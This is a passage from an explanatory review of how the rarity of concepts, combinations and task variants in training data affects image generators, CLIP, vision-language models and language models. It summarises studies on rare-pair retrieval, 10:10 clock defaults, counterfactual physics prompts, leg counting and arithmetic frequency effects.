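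The inserted tasks are also unlike the instructions people give. They are three-token strings with arbitrary meanings, and the models had no post-training that might have taught them to follow a rule stated in words. The theory assumes that no two tasks share a feature, but a new instruction usually reuses many features the model already needs for other tasks.

Sharing features between tasks could change the ranking considerably. Suppose the common task in the worked example also used the rare task's first feature, with a strength of 0.1. The feature's utility would be 0.109, with 0.01 from the rare task and 0.099 from the common one. It would move from tenth place to fourth, and a model with room for only four features would keep it. The library's rule about not revealing how a novel ends is probably closer to this case than to "address analyze pony". Following the rule requires recognizing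 what an ending is, what it means to reveal one and whether someone has returned a book, all of which are useful in many other tasks.

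## Rare combinations of common concepts

A request for a tuba in an aquarium differs from a request for a wormsnake because training data contain many pictures of tubas and of aquariums, but perhaps none of the two together. If a model needed examples of every pairing, no dataset would be large enough, because 22,000 common caption words make about 240 million pairs. But if a model can learn each concept separately and combine them on request, the frequency of the individual concepts should predict success, whether or not the pairing appeared in training.

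### Finding photographs of unseen combinations

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested eleven CLIP models on combinations of objects missing from their training data. They started from two standard retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the ordinary photograph that matches a caption, or the reverse. Using Udandarao and colleagues' counting method, they kept the items whose objects each appear somewhere in the model's training data but never all together. They counted a retrieval as correct if the right item was among the model's top ten.

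The models did about as well on the unseen combinations as on the known ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse, but still well, when searching for captions.

To predict success on a combination, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

An object with 100 training images and another with 1,000,000 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each. Multiplying the frequencies rests on the assumption that the objects are independent, so the chance of retrieving the right item is the chance of handling the first object times the chance of handling the second. A simple search engine would work this way if it looked for photographs with a dog and then kept those that also had a bicycle. If it recognized dogs 90% of the time and bicycles 60%, it would succeed on 54% of requests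 for both. The geometric mean follows exactly from this assumption only if each object's chance of success is a power of its frequency, so for CLIP it is an approximation.

Success rose with this average for every model, on both known and unseen combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues fitted the trend to single items rather than binned averages, and every fit was significant at the 1% level. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but frequency may still be a poor way to separate successes from failures.

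They conclude that the less common object is the bottleneck. This is true mainly in practice, because in the formula a tenfold increase in images has the same effect for either object. That increase takes 900 more images for an object that has 100, and nine million more for one that has a million.

Some of the "unseen" combinations probably did occur in training, because the strict count misses real examples, as it probably did for single concepts in LAION-400M. In the caption search, it classed 89% to 98% of items as unseen, largely because photographs contain background objects that captions seldom mention. An item with three or more objects can also count as unseen even if every pair of them is familiar. Both problems would make performance on known and unseen combinations look more similar than it is.

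### Pairs that rarely occur together

Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie reached a less optimistic result in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They measured each pair of words by its pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ].

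Suppose one word appears in 4 million of 400 million captions and another in 400,000. The first word is in 1% of all captions, so by chance it should appear in 1% of the second word's captions, or 4,000. If the two appear together only 40 times, the ratio of actual to expected joint appearances is 0.01, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about −4.6. If the second word appeared in only 4,000 captions, chance would predict 40 joint appearances, and the PMI would be zero. The raw count is 40 in both cases, but PMI distinguishes a rare pairing of common words from a pairing that is rare because one of its words is rare.

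Qu and Xie calculated PMI between pairs of the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They chose 200,000 pairs that each combine an ImageNet class with something else that can be pictured. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator made a picture from it, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was tested on identifying the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

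As with the binned correlations for single concepts, the link between PMI and accuracy is far weaker for individual pictures. If PMI values follow a bell curve and accuracy rises linearly with PMI, a 14-point accuracy gap between the extremes implies a correlation of only about 0.07.

Increasing model size barely reduced the effect. Across four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap fell from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest. Size helped far more with the single rare concepts in *Let It Wag!*.

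The image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would explain some of CLIP's errors. To check this, Qu and Xie took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a picture of another object at a random position, covering at most a tenth of the image. The main object was unchanged, but accuracy still varied with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

Neither test shows whether unfamiliar combinations lower CLIP's accuracy or familiar ones raise it. A dustpan in a photograph makes "broom" a more likely answer, so CLIP might score higher on a broom beside a dustpan than on one beside a saxophone, even if it recognises the broom itself equally well in both photographs.

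The effect carries over to systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's output to a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version that uses the LAION-400M CLIP and found a 15-point gap in accuracy between questions with high-PMI and low-PMI words on each of two standard tests (4 points for yes-or-no questions). LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together, which suggests that it was partly relying on which things usually appear together. The public version of LLaVA uses OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, but the PMI values from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy about as well.

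Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of the same kind from 10 points to 1. On the generated pictures, it helped little more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs did. CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted objects rather than to cope with rare pairs in general. *Worse Together*, the version of the work presented in 2026, nevertheless calls fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values a "promising strategy" in its abstract.

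### How both results can hold

Wiedemer and colleagues' models search for something that matches a whole caption, so recognising any of the objects helps. Qu and Xie's models have to name one object, and the other object is at best a hint and can be a distraction. The studies also score models differently, and a model could lose 14 points of accuracy on its first choice but still put the right item in its top ten nearly as often.

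The images also come from different sources. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, so even combinations missing from one dataset are plausible. Qu and Xie covered the whole range of PMI, including pairs that a language model had to fit into one sentence.

A count of zero also differs from a low PMI. In a collection of 3 million pairs, an object that appears 300 times and another that appears 1,000 times would be expected to appear together 0.1 times by chance, so their absence is almost no evidence of whether they belong together. A strongly negative PMI is possible only for words common enough that chance would have produced many joint appearances. Qu and Xie's lowest 5% is therefore much closer to common concepts that rarely appear together, like the tuba in the aquarium, while many of Wiedemer and colleagues' unseen combinations may involve uncommon objects.

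CLIP, then, seems to handle a new combination fairly well when its parts are common in the training data. When the second object is a distraction, an unlikely pairing lowers its score by perhaps another 10 to 15 points at the extremes. Testing the models on both tasks with the same low-PMI pictures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

### Missing attributes in generated images

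Drawing a combination is harder than recognising one, because the model has to attach one part to the other. Image generators often drop or misplace an attribute that rarely appears with the object. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling", which even methods built to bind attributes to the right object fail to draw correctly. Sometimes the model draws both parts but doesn't join them. In an example from *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a request for a butterfly-shaped bowl produced an ordinary bowl and a separate butterfly.

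In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) measured how often video generators replace an unusual combination with the usual one, using 400 prompts for possible but uncommon things, such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night. GPT-4o judged that the open model Mochi produced the common version in 47% of its videos, and that two other open models did so in 38% and 52%. When Kang and Zwicker asked Mochi for the common version of the beach, the video closely resembled the one it had made for "a snowy beach with waves". In that case, at least, Mochi appears to have substituted the usual scene rather than made a garbled attempt at the requested one.

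However, models can also omit a concept when the combination is common. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away From Mode Collisions*, note that even the prompt "a cat and a dog" sometimes produces only one of the animals. They suspect that a concept the model learned strongly can suppress the others in the same prompt. A fair estimate of how much rarity raises the failure rate would subtract the rate for common pairs from the rate for rare ones.

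*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran a controlled frequency test, asking Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals, and found that the model did worse as the animal became rarer in LAION-400M. But a rare animal is harder to draw with or without the pattern, so this test also doesn't separate the rarity of the combination from the rarity of its parts.

### Starting from a common prompt

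Park, Kim and colleagues found that the same model drew flower-patterned animals much better if they gave it the prompt "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps and then returned to the real request. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps. It uses the prompt at every step, so the prompt can change along the way. Early steps mostly fix the layout and shapes, and later ones add texture.

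Their method, R2F, automates the trick without retraining the image model. For the prompt "a hairy frog", it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the prompt into objects and looks for unusual combinations. It finds "hairy frog" and replaces the noun with one that suits the attribute better, giving "hairy animal".
2. The language model rates how much visual detail the unusual feature needs, from 1 to 5. A shape needs little and a texture needs a lot. The rating sets how long the common prompt stays in use, from about 5 of the 50 steps to about 40.
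3. Until that point, the image model alternates between the common and the rare prompt from one step to the next. After it, the model uses only the original request.

Park, Kim and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which a picture has two coordinates, one for the attribute and one for the object. The generator's estimate for a furry frog is centred correctly but has a spread of 20 along the attribute coordinate, where the true spread is 1. Its estimate for a furry dog is accurate but lies 10 units away along the object coordinate. Mixing the two, with a weight of 0.8 on the frog and 0.2 on the dog, moves the result 2 units toward the dog and cuts the spread from 20 to about 2.2. The error, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, falls from 19 to about 2.3 because the reduction in spread outweighs the shift toward the dog.

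This model assumes that the generator's estimate of what a furry frog looks like is noisy but centred in the right place. It therefore fits random errors better than the collapse Kang and Zwicker describe, in which the generator consistently draws a smooth frog.

ADAPT keeps the alternation but replaces the language model's rating, which can vary between runs. Instead, it tracks scores for how strongly each word of the prompt affects any one part of the picture, and switches from the common concept to the rare one when those scores fall below a threshold. It also takes the rare prompt's overall representation, removes what it shares with the common prompt's, and adds the rest to the common prompt's.

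The alternation appears to matter more than the order of the prompts. When Lee and colleagues started with the common concepts and gradually replaced them without alternating, the image model did worse than with the plain request. However, *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports that a gradual transition can help in other designs.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, use the common prompt in the opposite way. They object that R2F imports unwanted features from it, so that a "bearded apple" guided by "a bearded person" comes out misshapen. Their method, CI-Diff, instead compares the model's predictions for "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus" at each step and exaggerates the difference:

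new prediction = usual prediction + s × (prediction for the rare prompt − prediction for the common prompt).

Subtracting the prediction for an ordinary octopus from the prediction for a hairy one should leave mostly hairiness. Applying this difference at a strength s of 5 worked best on average, but at 9 the octopus became a blur. To protect its shape, CI-Diff also supplies an outline taken from a picture of an ordinary octopus. Subtracting the prediction for something irrelevant, such as "a car", also improved on the plain model, though by less than subtracting the ordinary octopus did. Part of the gain may therefore come from the outline, or from giving the prompt more weight overall, rather than from isolating the unusual attribute.

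Kang and Zwicker's correction for video is similar. When the prompt asks for a snowy beach, it estimates at each step the direction that leads toward a tropical beach and removes that component from the update. This lowered Mochi's rate of falling back on the common version from 47% to 31%. Listing the common version as something to avoid lowered the rate only to 44% and produced nearly black frames, because tropical and snowy beaches share most of their content.

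### RareBench scores

Most of these methods report results on RareBench, a set of 320 prompts that Park, Kim and colleagues built with the help of a GPT model. The prompts are split evenly into eight categories. Five categories cover single objects with an odd property, shape, texture or action, or several of these at once ("a rainbow elephant spitting fire"). The other three combine several objects. GPT-4 classified 98% of the prompts as containing something rare, so "rare" here is based on a language model's classification rather than a count of training images.

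The table shows the average scores, out of 100, that GPT-4o gave for how well each picture matches its prompt. RADIANCE compares the unfinished picture with reference images of the object and the attribute, then strengthens whichever is weaker in the picture.

| Image model | Alone | With R2F | With ADAPT | With RADIANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.9 | – | – | 44.0 |
| SDXL | 52.0 | 60.2 | – | – |
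| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | – | 84.7 |

The first column shows that plain models more than doubled their scores from version 1.5 to version 3.5, and that version 3.5 without R2F matches version 3.0 with it. The prompts are equally strange for every model, so one model's score on rare combinations is a poor guide to the next model's score. All four of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

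R2F's measured gain also depends partly on the grader. For odd properties such as hairiness, adding R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's score from 49 to 89 when GPT-4o graded the images, and from 67 to 86 when people did. Averaged over all eight categories, the gain was 14 points with GPT-4o and about 7 with human raters. Jiang and colleagues used a different automatic grading method and found a gain of only 1.5 points. By that method, CI-Diff raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 79 to 88, but these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

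A simpler alternative to R2F is to reword the prompt. When GPT-4o paraphrased the single-object prompts to make them easier to draw, Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score rose from 63 to 67, compared with 81 for R2F. Paraphrasing did better than R2F on odd actions (86 against 80) but lowered the score for odd shapes. A violin with an ax-shaped body remained nearly impossible to draw however GPT-4o described it, but R2F could draw it, so the wording was not the main obstacle for that prompt.

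### Whether the model can make the image at all

None of these methods changes the image model's weights, so their successes suggest that the model could already draw many of the combinations it got wrong. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues had made a similar point in *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2024). They changed only the random noise from which the model starts, and the model drew rare concepts correctly when they chose noise to suit a few reference images.

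Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, examined the question with training data they could control. They trained small image models on pictures of one coloured shape partly behind another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The data covered 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures of each. They compared ordinary prompting with steering as ways to produce a given combination. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation of the prompt, or to a layer in the middle of the network. They found the vector by fitting it to example pictures of the target combination, without changing the model's weights.

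With balanced data, prompts and steering at the prompt stage both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then made one feature rarer, such as red in the back position, while red shapes still appeared in front. Accuracy declined slowly until the feature appeared in about 1% of the pictures, then dropped sharply. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts for one failed completely, but steering still succeeded more than half the time.

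In another experiment, the back shape in the training images was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts couldn't separate the two features, but steering produced blue squares and red circles with moderate success. Adding a few blue shapes that weren't circles to the training data quickly improved the results. This is the clearest case here of a model that can produce a combination absent from its training data but doesn't when prompted.

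Steering needs example pictures of the target, so it supplies some information that the prompt lacks. Adding a single vector to a frozen model is unlikely to give it the ability to draw a square, but the vector may supply the square's position. The steering result is best read as an upper estimate of what a better prompt could achieve.

The 1% threshold is unlikely to carry over to web data. In these experiments, 1% was roughly 540 of 54,000 pictures. In LAION-400M it would be 4 million, far more than most unusual combinations could have, yet generators draw many of these combinations. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar sharp decline on photographs of faces with and without hats, which is evidence that a threshold exists but not that it is 1%.

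Steering was much less successful when the training captions omitted features. If the captions never mentioned the colour of the back shape, prompting produced the right colour about as often as chance. Steering did better, but both methods got worse quickly as the captions mentioned fewer features. When the captions named fewer than two of the four features, average accuracy fell below 30%, even though the pictures were as varied as before.

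## Image requests that contradict the usual picture

Some requests describe an ordinary scene that differs from what an image model usually draws. A clock at 6:50 is an everyday sight, but a model asked for one has to depart from the 10:10 it tends to draw by default. Failures are easy to measure with clocks because the angles of the two hands show whether the model followed the prompt.

### Four ways to ask for a time

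Cazzaniga tested 52 image models on a commercial platform called Magnific in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks (wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks). The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed:

1. The prompt gave no time.
2. The prompt gave the times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
3. The prompt described the hands in words. For 6:50, the hour hand pointed five sixths of the way from the 6 to the 7, and the minute hand pointed exactly at the 10.
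4. The prompt used the same words and came with a plain drawing of three dials showing the right times.

All 52 models received the prompt that didn't specify a time. The 20 current models also received the other prompts, except that two of them could not accept a drawing.

Two AI models read the clocks without knowing which model had drawn them, what the prompt had said or which times were correct. A clock counted as right if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. The two readers agreed on 96% of the clocks. A third AI model voted on the rest, and Cazzaniga settled the few that were still unresolved. AI models often misread clocks, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the agreed readings by eye, so both readers may have misread some clocks in the same way.

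When the prompt didn't specify a time, 67% of the pictures from the 52 models showed 10:10 on all three clocks. The table gives the results for the 20 current models.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks right | Single clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | – | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 43% | 25% |
| Hands in words | 30% | 18% | 46% | 22% |
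| Words and drawing | 75% | 2% | 83% | 5% |

Among the 18 models that accept a drawing, providing one instead of digits raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points. Twelve of the models were also available on a second platform, where they gave nearly the same results.

Results varied widely around the 34% average for digits. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone, and Seedream 5 Pro did so when the prompt used digits. Eleven of the 20 models never got all three clocks right from digits. Three of these (Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5) set every clock to 10:10 regardless of the requested time.

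How often a model draws the usual picture by default is a poor guide to whether it will follow a request for a different one. Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 clocks to 10:10 and got none of the nine right. Across the 20 models, the correlation between how often a model drew 10:10 when given no time and how often it was correct when given digits is −0.24, and it becomes slightly positive without the two GPT models. In the odds model's terms, the image models seem to differ more in the strength of the instruction than in the prior odds. But the comparison is coarse, because a model that drew 10:10 on all 27 clocks could have prior odds of a hundred to one or a million to one.

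The developers presumably trained these models on broadly similar photographs from the web, so the prevalence of clocks showing 10:10 can't by itself explain why one model got nine out of nine and another got none.

### What the drawing shows

Five models, including Flux.3 and Ideogram 4.5, got no pictures right from digits but got at least seven of nine right with the drawing, so they can evidently draw hands at these angles.

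The prompts that described the hands in words help show why models fail without the drawing. If a model's only problem were working out where the hands go at 6:50, telling it that the minute hand points at the 10 should help. On average it didn't, and the share of fully correct pictures was 4 points lower than with digits (95% interval: 10 lower to 1 higher). The models that kept drawing 10:10 can draw the requested hands, but text doesn't get them to do it, which points to default substitution.

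Default substitution doesn't explain every error. With digits, 309 of 540 clocks were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Most of the others had hands in unrelated positions, and a few had the hour and minute hands swapped. The drawing also reduced the share of clocks with hands in unrelated positions from 23% to 9%, so it probably helps with the geometry in general as well as with avoiding 10:10.

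Some models also copied the drawing's flat, simple look, and a simpler dial may be easier to draw correctly. Cazzaniga suggests repeating the test with a drawing that has no hands, which would show how much of the gain comes from the dial's appearance. Nano Banana Pro, like Krea 2, stayed weak even with the drawing. It got 1 of its 9 pictures right, although it got 8 of 18 right on the other platform.

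Cazzaniga did not count clocks in any training set, so the link between the default and training frequency remains an inference. Güzelant and colleagues partially tested it with a fine-tuning set that covered 712 of the 720 possible times and in which 10:10 was less common than the average time. When they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the times written as ordinary text, accuracy stayed below 1%, far lower than when they supplied hand angles as numbers. Thousands of examples of rare times were therefore not enough when the request was given as text. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model, and the researchers left the part that reads the prompt unchanged, so a newer model might learn more from the same captions.

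### How often generators fall back on 10:10

Güzelant and colleagues also asked four generators for a range of times, and all four produced 10:10 most often.

| Generator | Pictures | Readable clocks showing 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 34% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47% |
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 48% |

These rates don't measure how often each generator fails. Fewer than 1% of the clocks from Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position, so most of the clocks that didn't show 10:10 were also wrong.

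The rates also depend on the prompt and the counting method. The two Flux.2 models in Cazzaniga's study set every clock to 10:10, compared with 48% here, but Cazzaniga counted any clock close to 10:10. The prompts also differed, and the studies may have used different versions of Flux.2.

The same problem appears with fractions of round objects. Generators asked for 40% of a pie often draw a whole pie or a conventional slice. Four older models came within 10 percentage points of the requested fraction about 20% of the time. Pictures unrelated to the request would do so roughly as often, since a window of 10 points on either side covers about a fifth of the range. The correlation between requested and drawn fractions was close to zero for all four models.

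### The full wine glass

A wine glass filled to the brim is another well-known test of the same kind. In *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, Pyatko (2025) reported that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed it, while GPT-4o drew glasses that were almost full and sometimes full. Changing the wording to "filled to the brim" made no difference. Pyatko attributes the failures to the scarcity of such photographs online, but gives no count.

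Stable Diffusion learned to draw fuller wine glasses without any new photographs. It generated 12,800 pairs of pictures, people or GPT-4o picked the better glass in each pair, and the model learned from those choices. A shortage of photographs therefore did not prevent the improvement, although Pyatko shows sample pictures instead of reporting a success rate, and his company sells this kind of human feedback. When Pyatko used a different training method, the model filled the glass completely, but with what looked more like beer. That would make sense if the model defaults to partly filled glasses for wine rather than for glasses in general.

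Evidence on newer models is anecdotal. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT* thought the image model that replaced DALL-E had solved the problem. *Follow Up*, a user's test of Nano Banana 2, reports that a plain request for a full glass still produced one with space below the rim.

### Changed laws of nature

Clock prompts state the result the user wants, but other requests state only a rule, and the model has to work out what the picture should contain. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer arrives, until the farmer comes to kill it.

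The benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from school physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. In an invented example, the changed law is that wood is denser than water. The factual prompt asks for a wooden block in a tank of water in the ordinary world. The explicit prompt states the changed law and adds that the block lies on the bottom. The implicit prompt states the law but not where the block is, so the model has to infer that it sinks.

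The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the 14 models tested. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, did the scoring. A second judge, Gemini 3 Pro, ranked the models similarly but agreed somewhat less well with human raters.

| Image model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 95 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 92 | 66 | 50 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 91 | 63 | 51 |
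| FLUX.2-dev | 81 | 42 | 26 |
| Qwen-Image | 83 | 35 | 24 |
| BAGEL | 80 | 29 | 16 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 88 | 44 | 30 |

Explicit prompts describe the result, so the drop in score from factual to explicit prompts mainly reflects models' failure to draw it. The further drop from explicit to implicit prompts mainly reflects their failure to infer it. The two drops are 28 and 8 points for Nano Banana Pro, and 39 and 16 points for FLUX.2-dev. The first drop was larger than the second for every model under this judge, and for every model except GPT-Image-1.5 when Gemini was the judge.

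The scoring method exaggerates this difference. If a model's factual picture scores below 50, the benchmark sets both counterfactual scores for that scenario to zero, which widens the drawing loss and narrows the inference loss. This can't matter much for the strongest models, whose factual scores average above 90, but their drawing losses are still larger than their inference losses.

When BAGEL reasoned in text before drawing, it scored 14 points higher on implicit prompts and 15 points higher on explicit ones. Explicit prompts, unlike implicit ones, leave nothing to infer, so reasoning seems to help the model carry out a strange request as well as understand it.

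Lei and colleagues nevertheless conclude from two further tests of ten open models that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck. The first test matched each of 113 rare concept pairs from an earlier collection with a common pair. The models averaged 97 on the common pairs and 85 on the rare ones. The second used simple symbols to test ordinary rules and altered ones, such as gravity pulling to the left. The models averaged 38 on the ordinary rules and 33 on the altered ones.

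The rule scores are far lower, but mostly because the models are bad at ordinary rules too. In both tests, scores on the unusual version are 12% to 13% lower, in relative terms, than on the ordinary version. The rare-pair test also shares a weakness with RareBench, since it doesn't count how often each pair occurs in the models' training data.

Models' tendency to draw the usual picture seems to come partly from the names in the prompt. When Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects and attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, all ten models scored higher. The average gain was only about 4 points, and the largest was 9, for FLUX.2-dev, so avoiding familiar words removes little of the problem.

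### Counting legs on a five-legged dog

Defaults also affect how models read images. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of 91 animals to add a leg, so that birds had three and mammals had five, and asked five leading vision-language models of the time to count the legs. The models nearly always answered that a five-legged dog had four legs. They were right 2.1% of the time overall and 2.5% of the time for mammals.

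The study also covered altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar subjects. The models averaged 17% accuracy across seven topics, and 76% of all answers matched the usual fact. They made no mistakes on a smaller set of unaltered pictures.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer models. Its test set has 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, so most of these errors were not random miscounts.

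The two studies used different pictures and questions, so the rise from 17% to about 50% between them does not measure progress. Within CounterCount, a high score on ordinary pictures is a poor predictor of the score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones, while the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about 4 points.

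Models made more mistakes when a part was removed than when one was added, perhaps because an extra leg is visible while a missing one leaves only a gap. They gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with something missing, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added.

### Whether the models see the extra leg

The visual information needed for a correct answer often reaches the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, and it counted legs with 95% accuracy. The error therefore seems to arise later, when the model combines the visual information with its prior knowledge.

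In the same study, removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of answers that matched the usual fact from 76% to 35%. CounterCount blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained only about 4 points. A warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts gained about the same. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, presumably because the picture still shows a parrot.

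Solved examples can help much more. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models other pictures with correct answers before each question. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they might show a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. With 16 examples, the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27 points on altered pictures across five tasks and only 3 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the format of the answer, the model should have gained about equally on both kinds of picture.

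This is stronger evidence of an unused ability than Cazzaniga's drawing, because the drawing contained the answer and the examples did not. But on the counting task, the method raised the same model's score by 29 points on altered pictures and lowered it by 6 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained much less overall. Vo and colleagues had found no benefit from examples of altered animals, and some of their models' responses expressed doubt that the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues used different models and mixed altered pictures with ordinary ones, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

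None of these studies counted training images or text, but Vo and colleagues ordered their topics from what they considered most to least popular. Accuracy rises from 2% for animals to 6% for logos, 9% for flags and 26% for chess pieces, as expected if popular subjects have stronger defaults. It then falls to 2% for the rows and columns of game boards. Boards have many lines to count, and that difficulty can easily outweigh the effect of popularity.

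A default can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers gave the number the surrounding pattern implied. The researchers invented the grids for the test, so the models can't have learned the expected number from earlier pictures of them.

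## Rare tasks and task variants in language models

Language models are easier to score than image generators because a sum or a deciphered message is either right or wrong. Two early studies compared models' answers to arithmetic and factual questions with counts from the training data.

### Sums and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model. Its developers had published the training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, usually after a few solved examples. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared the model's accuracy on the top and bottom tenths.

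With two solved examples, the model got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths was 78 percentage points. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the gap there was very small once the prompt included eight examples. Rarity matters little when the right answer is clear, as in the odds model above.

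Even the least frequent of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so none is rare in the ordinary sense. Some of the 78-point difference probably reflects difficulty. The top tenth contains only about ten numbers, and many of them are presumably small or round, like 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply by than 87. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer, and the model still scored more than 20 points higher on 24, which is more common.

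McCoy and colleagues later controlled for the size of the numbers in a counting task. They picked numbers at least twice as common in web text as their close neighbours, then asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to count the items in lists of each length. Both models were much more accurate when the right answer was the common number. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

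For factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, about the same as the steepest slopes for CLIP.

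Counting the subject or the answer alone predicts accuracy less well than counting the documents that contain both. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count alone correlated with accuracy. Models therefore don't seem to recall an obscure fact more easily when its subject is famous.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that five public corpora ranked the same questions very similarly by document count, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. When a model's training data are secret, it is therefore reasonable to use a public corpus to estimate what the model was trained on, at least for facts like these.

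### Common and rare versions of the same task

No rule leads from Dante to Florence, so a model has to remember the answer. Many other tasks follow a rule that works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, and a model that had learned the rule would not need to have seen each case. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted that three kinds of frequency would matter even for such tasks:

- **Task frequency:** models do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.
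- **Output probability:** models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the text they start from is likely, but this matters less.

McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher mentioned earlier, in which "book" becomes "dqqm" with a shift of 2 and "obbx" with a shift of 13. They encoded 100 ordinary news sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, then told the models the shift and gave them an example.

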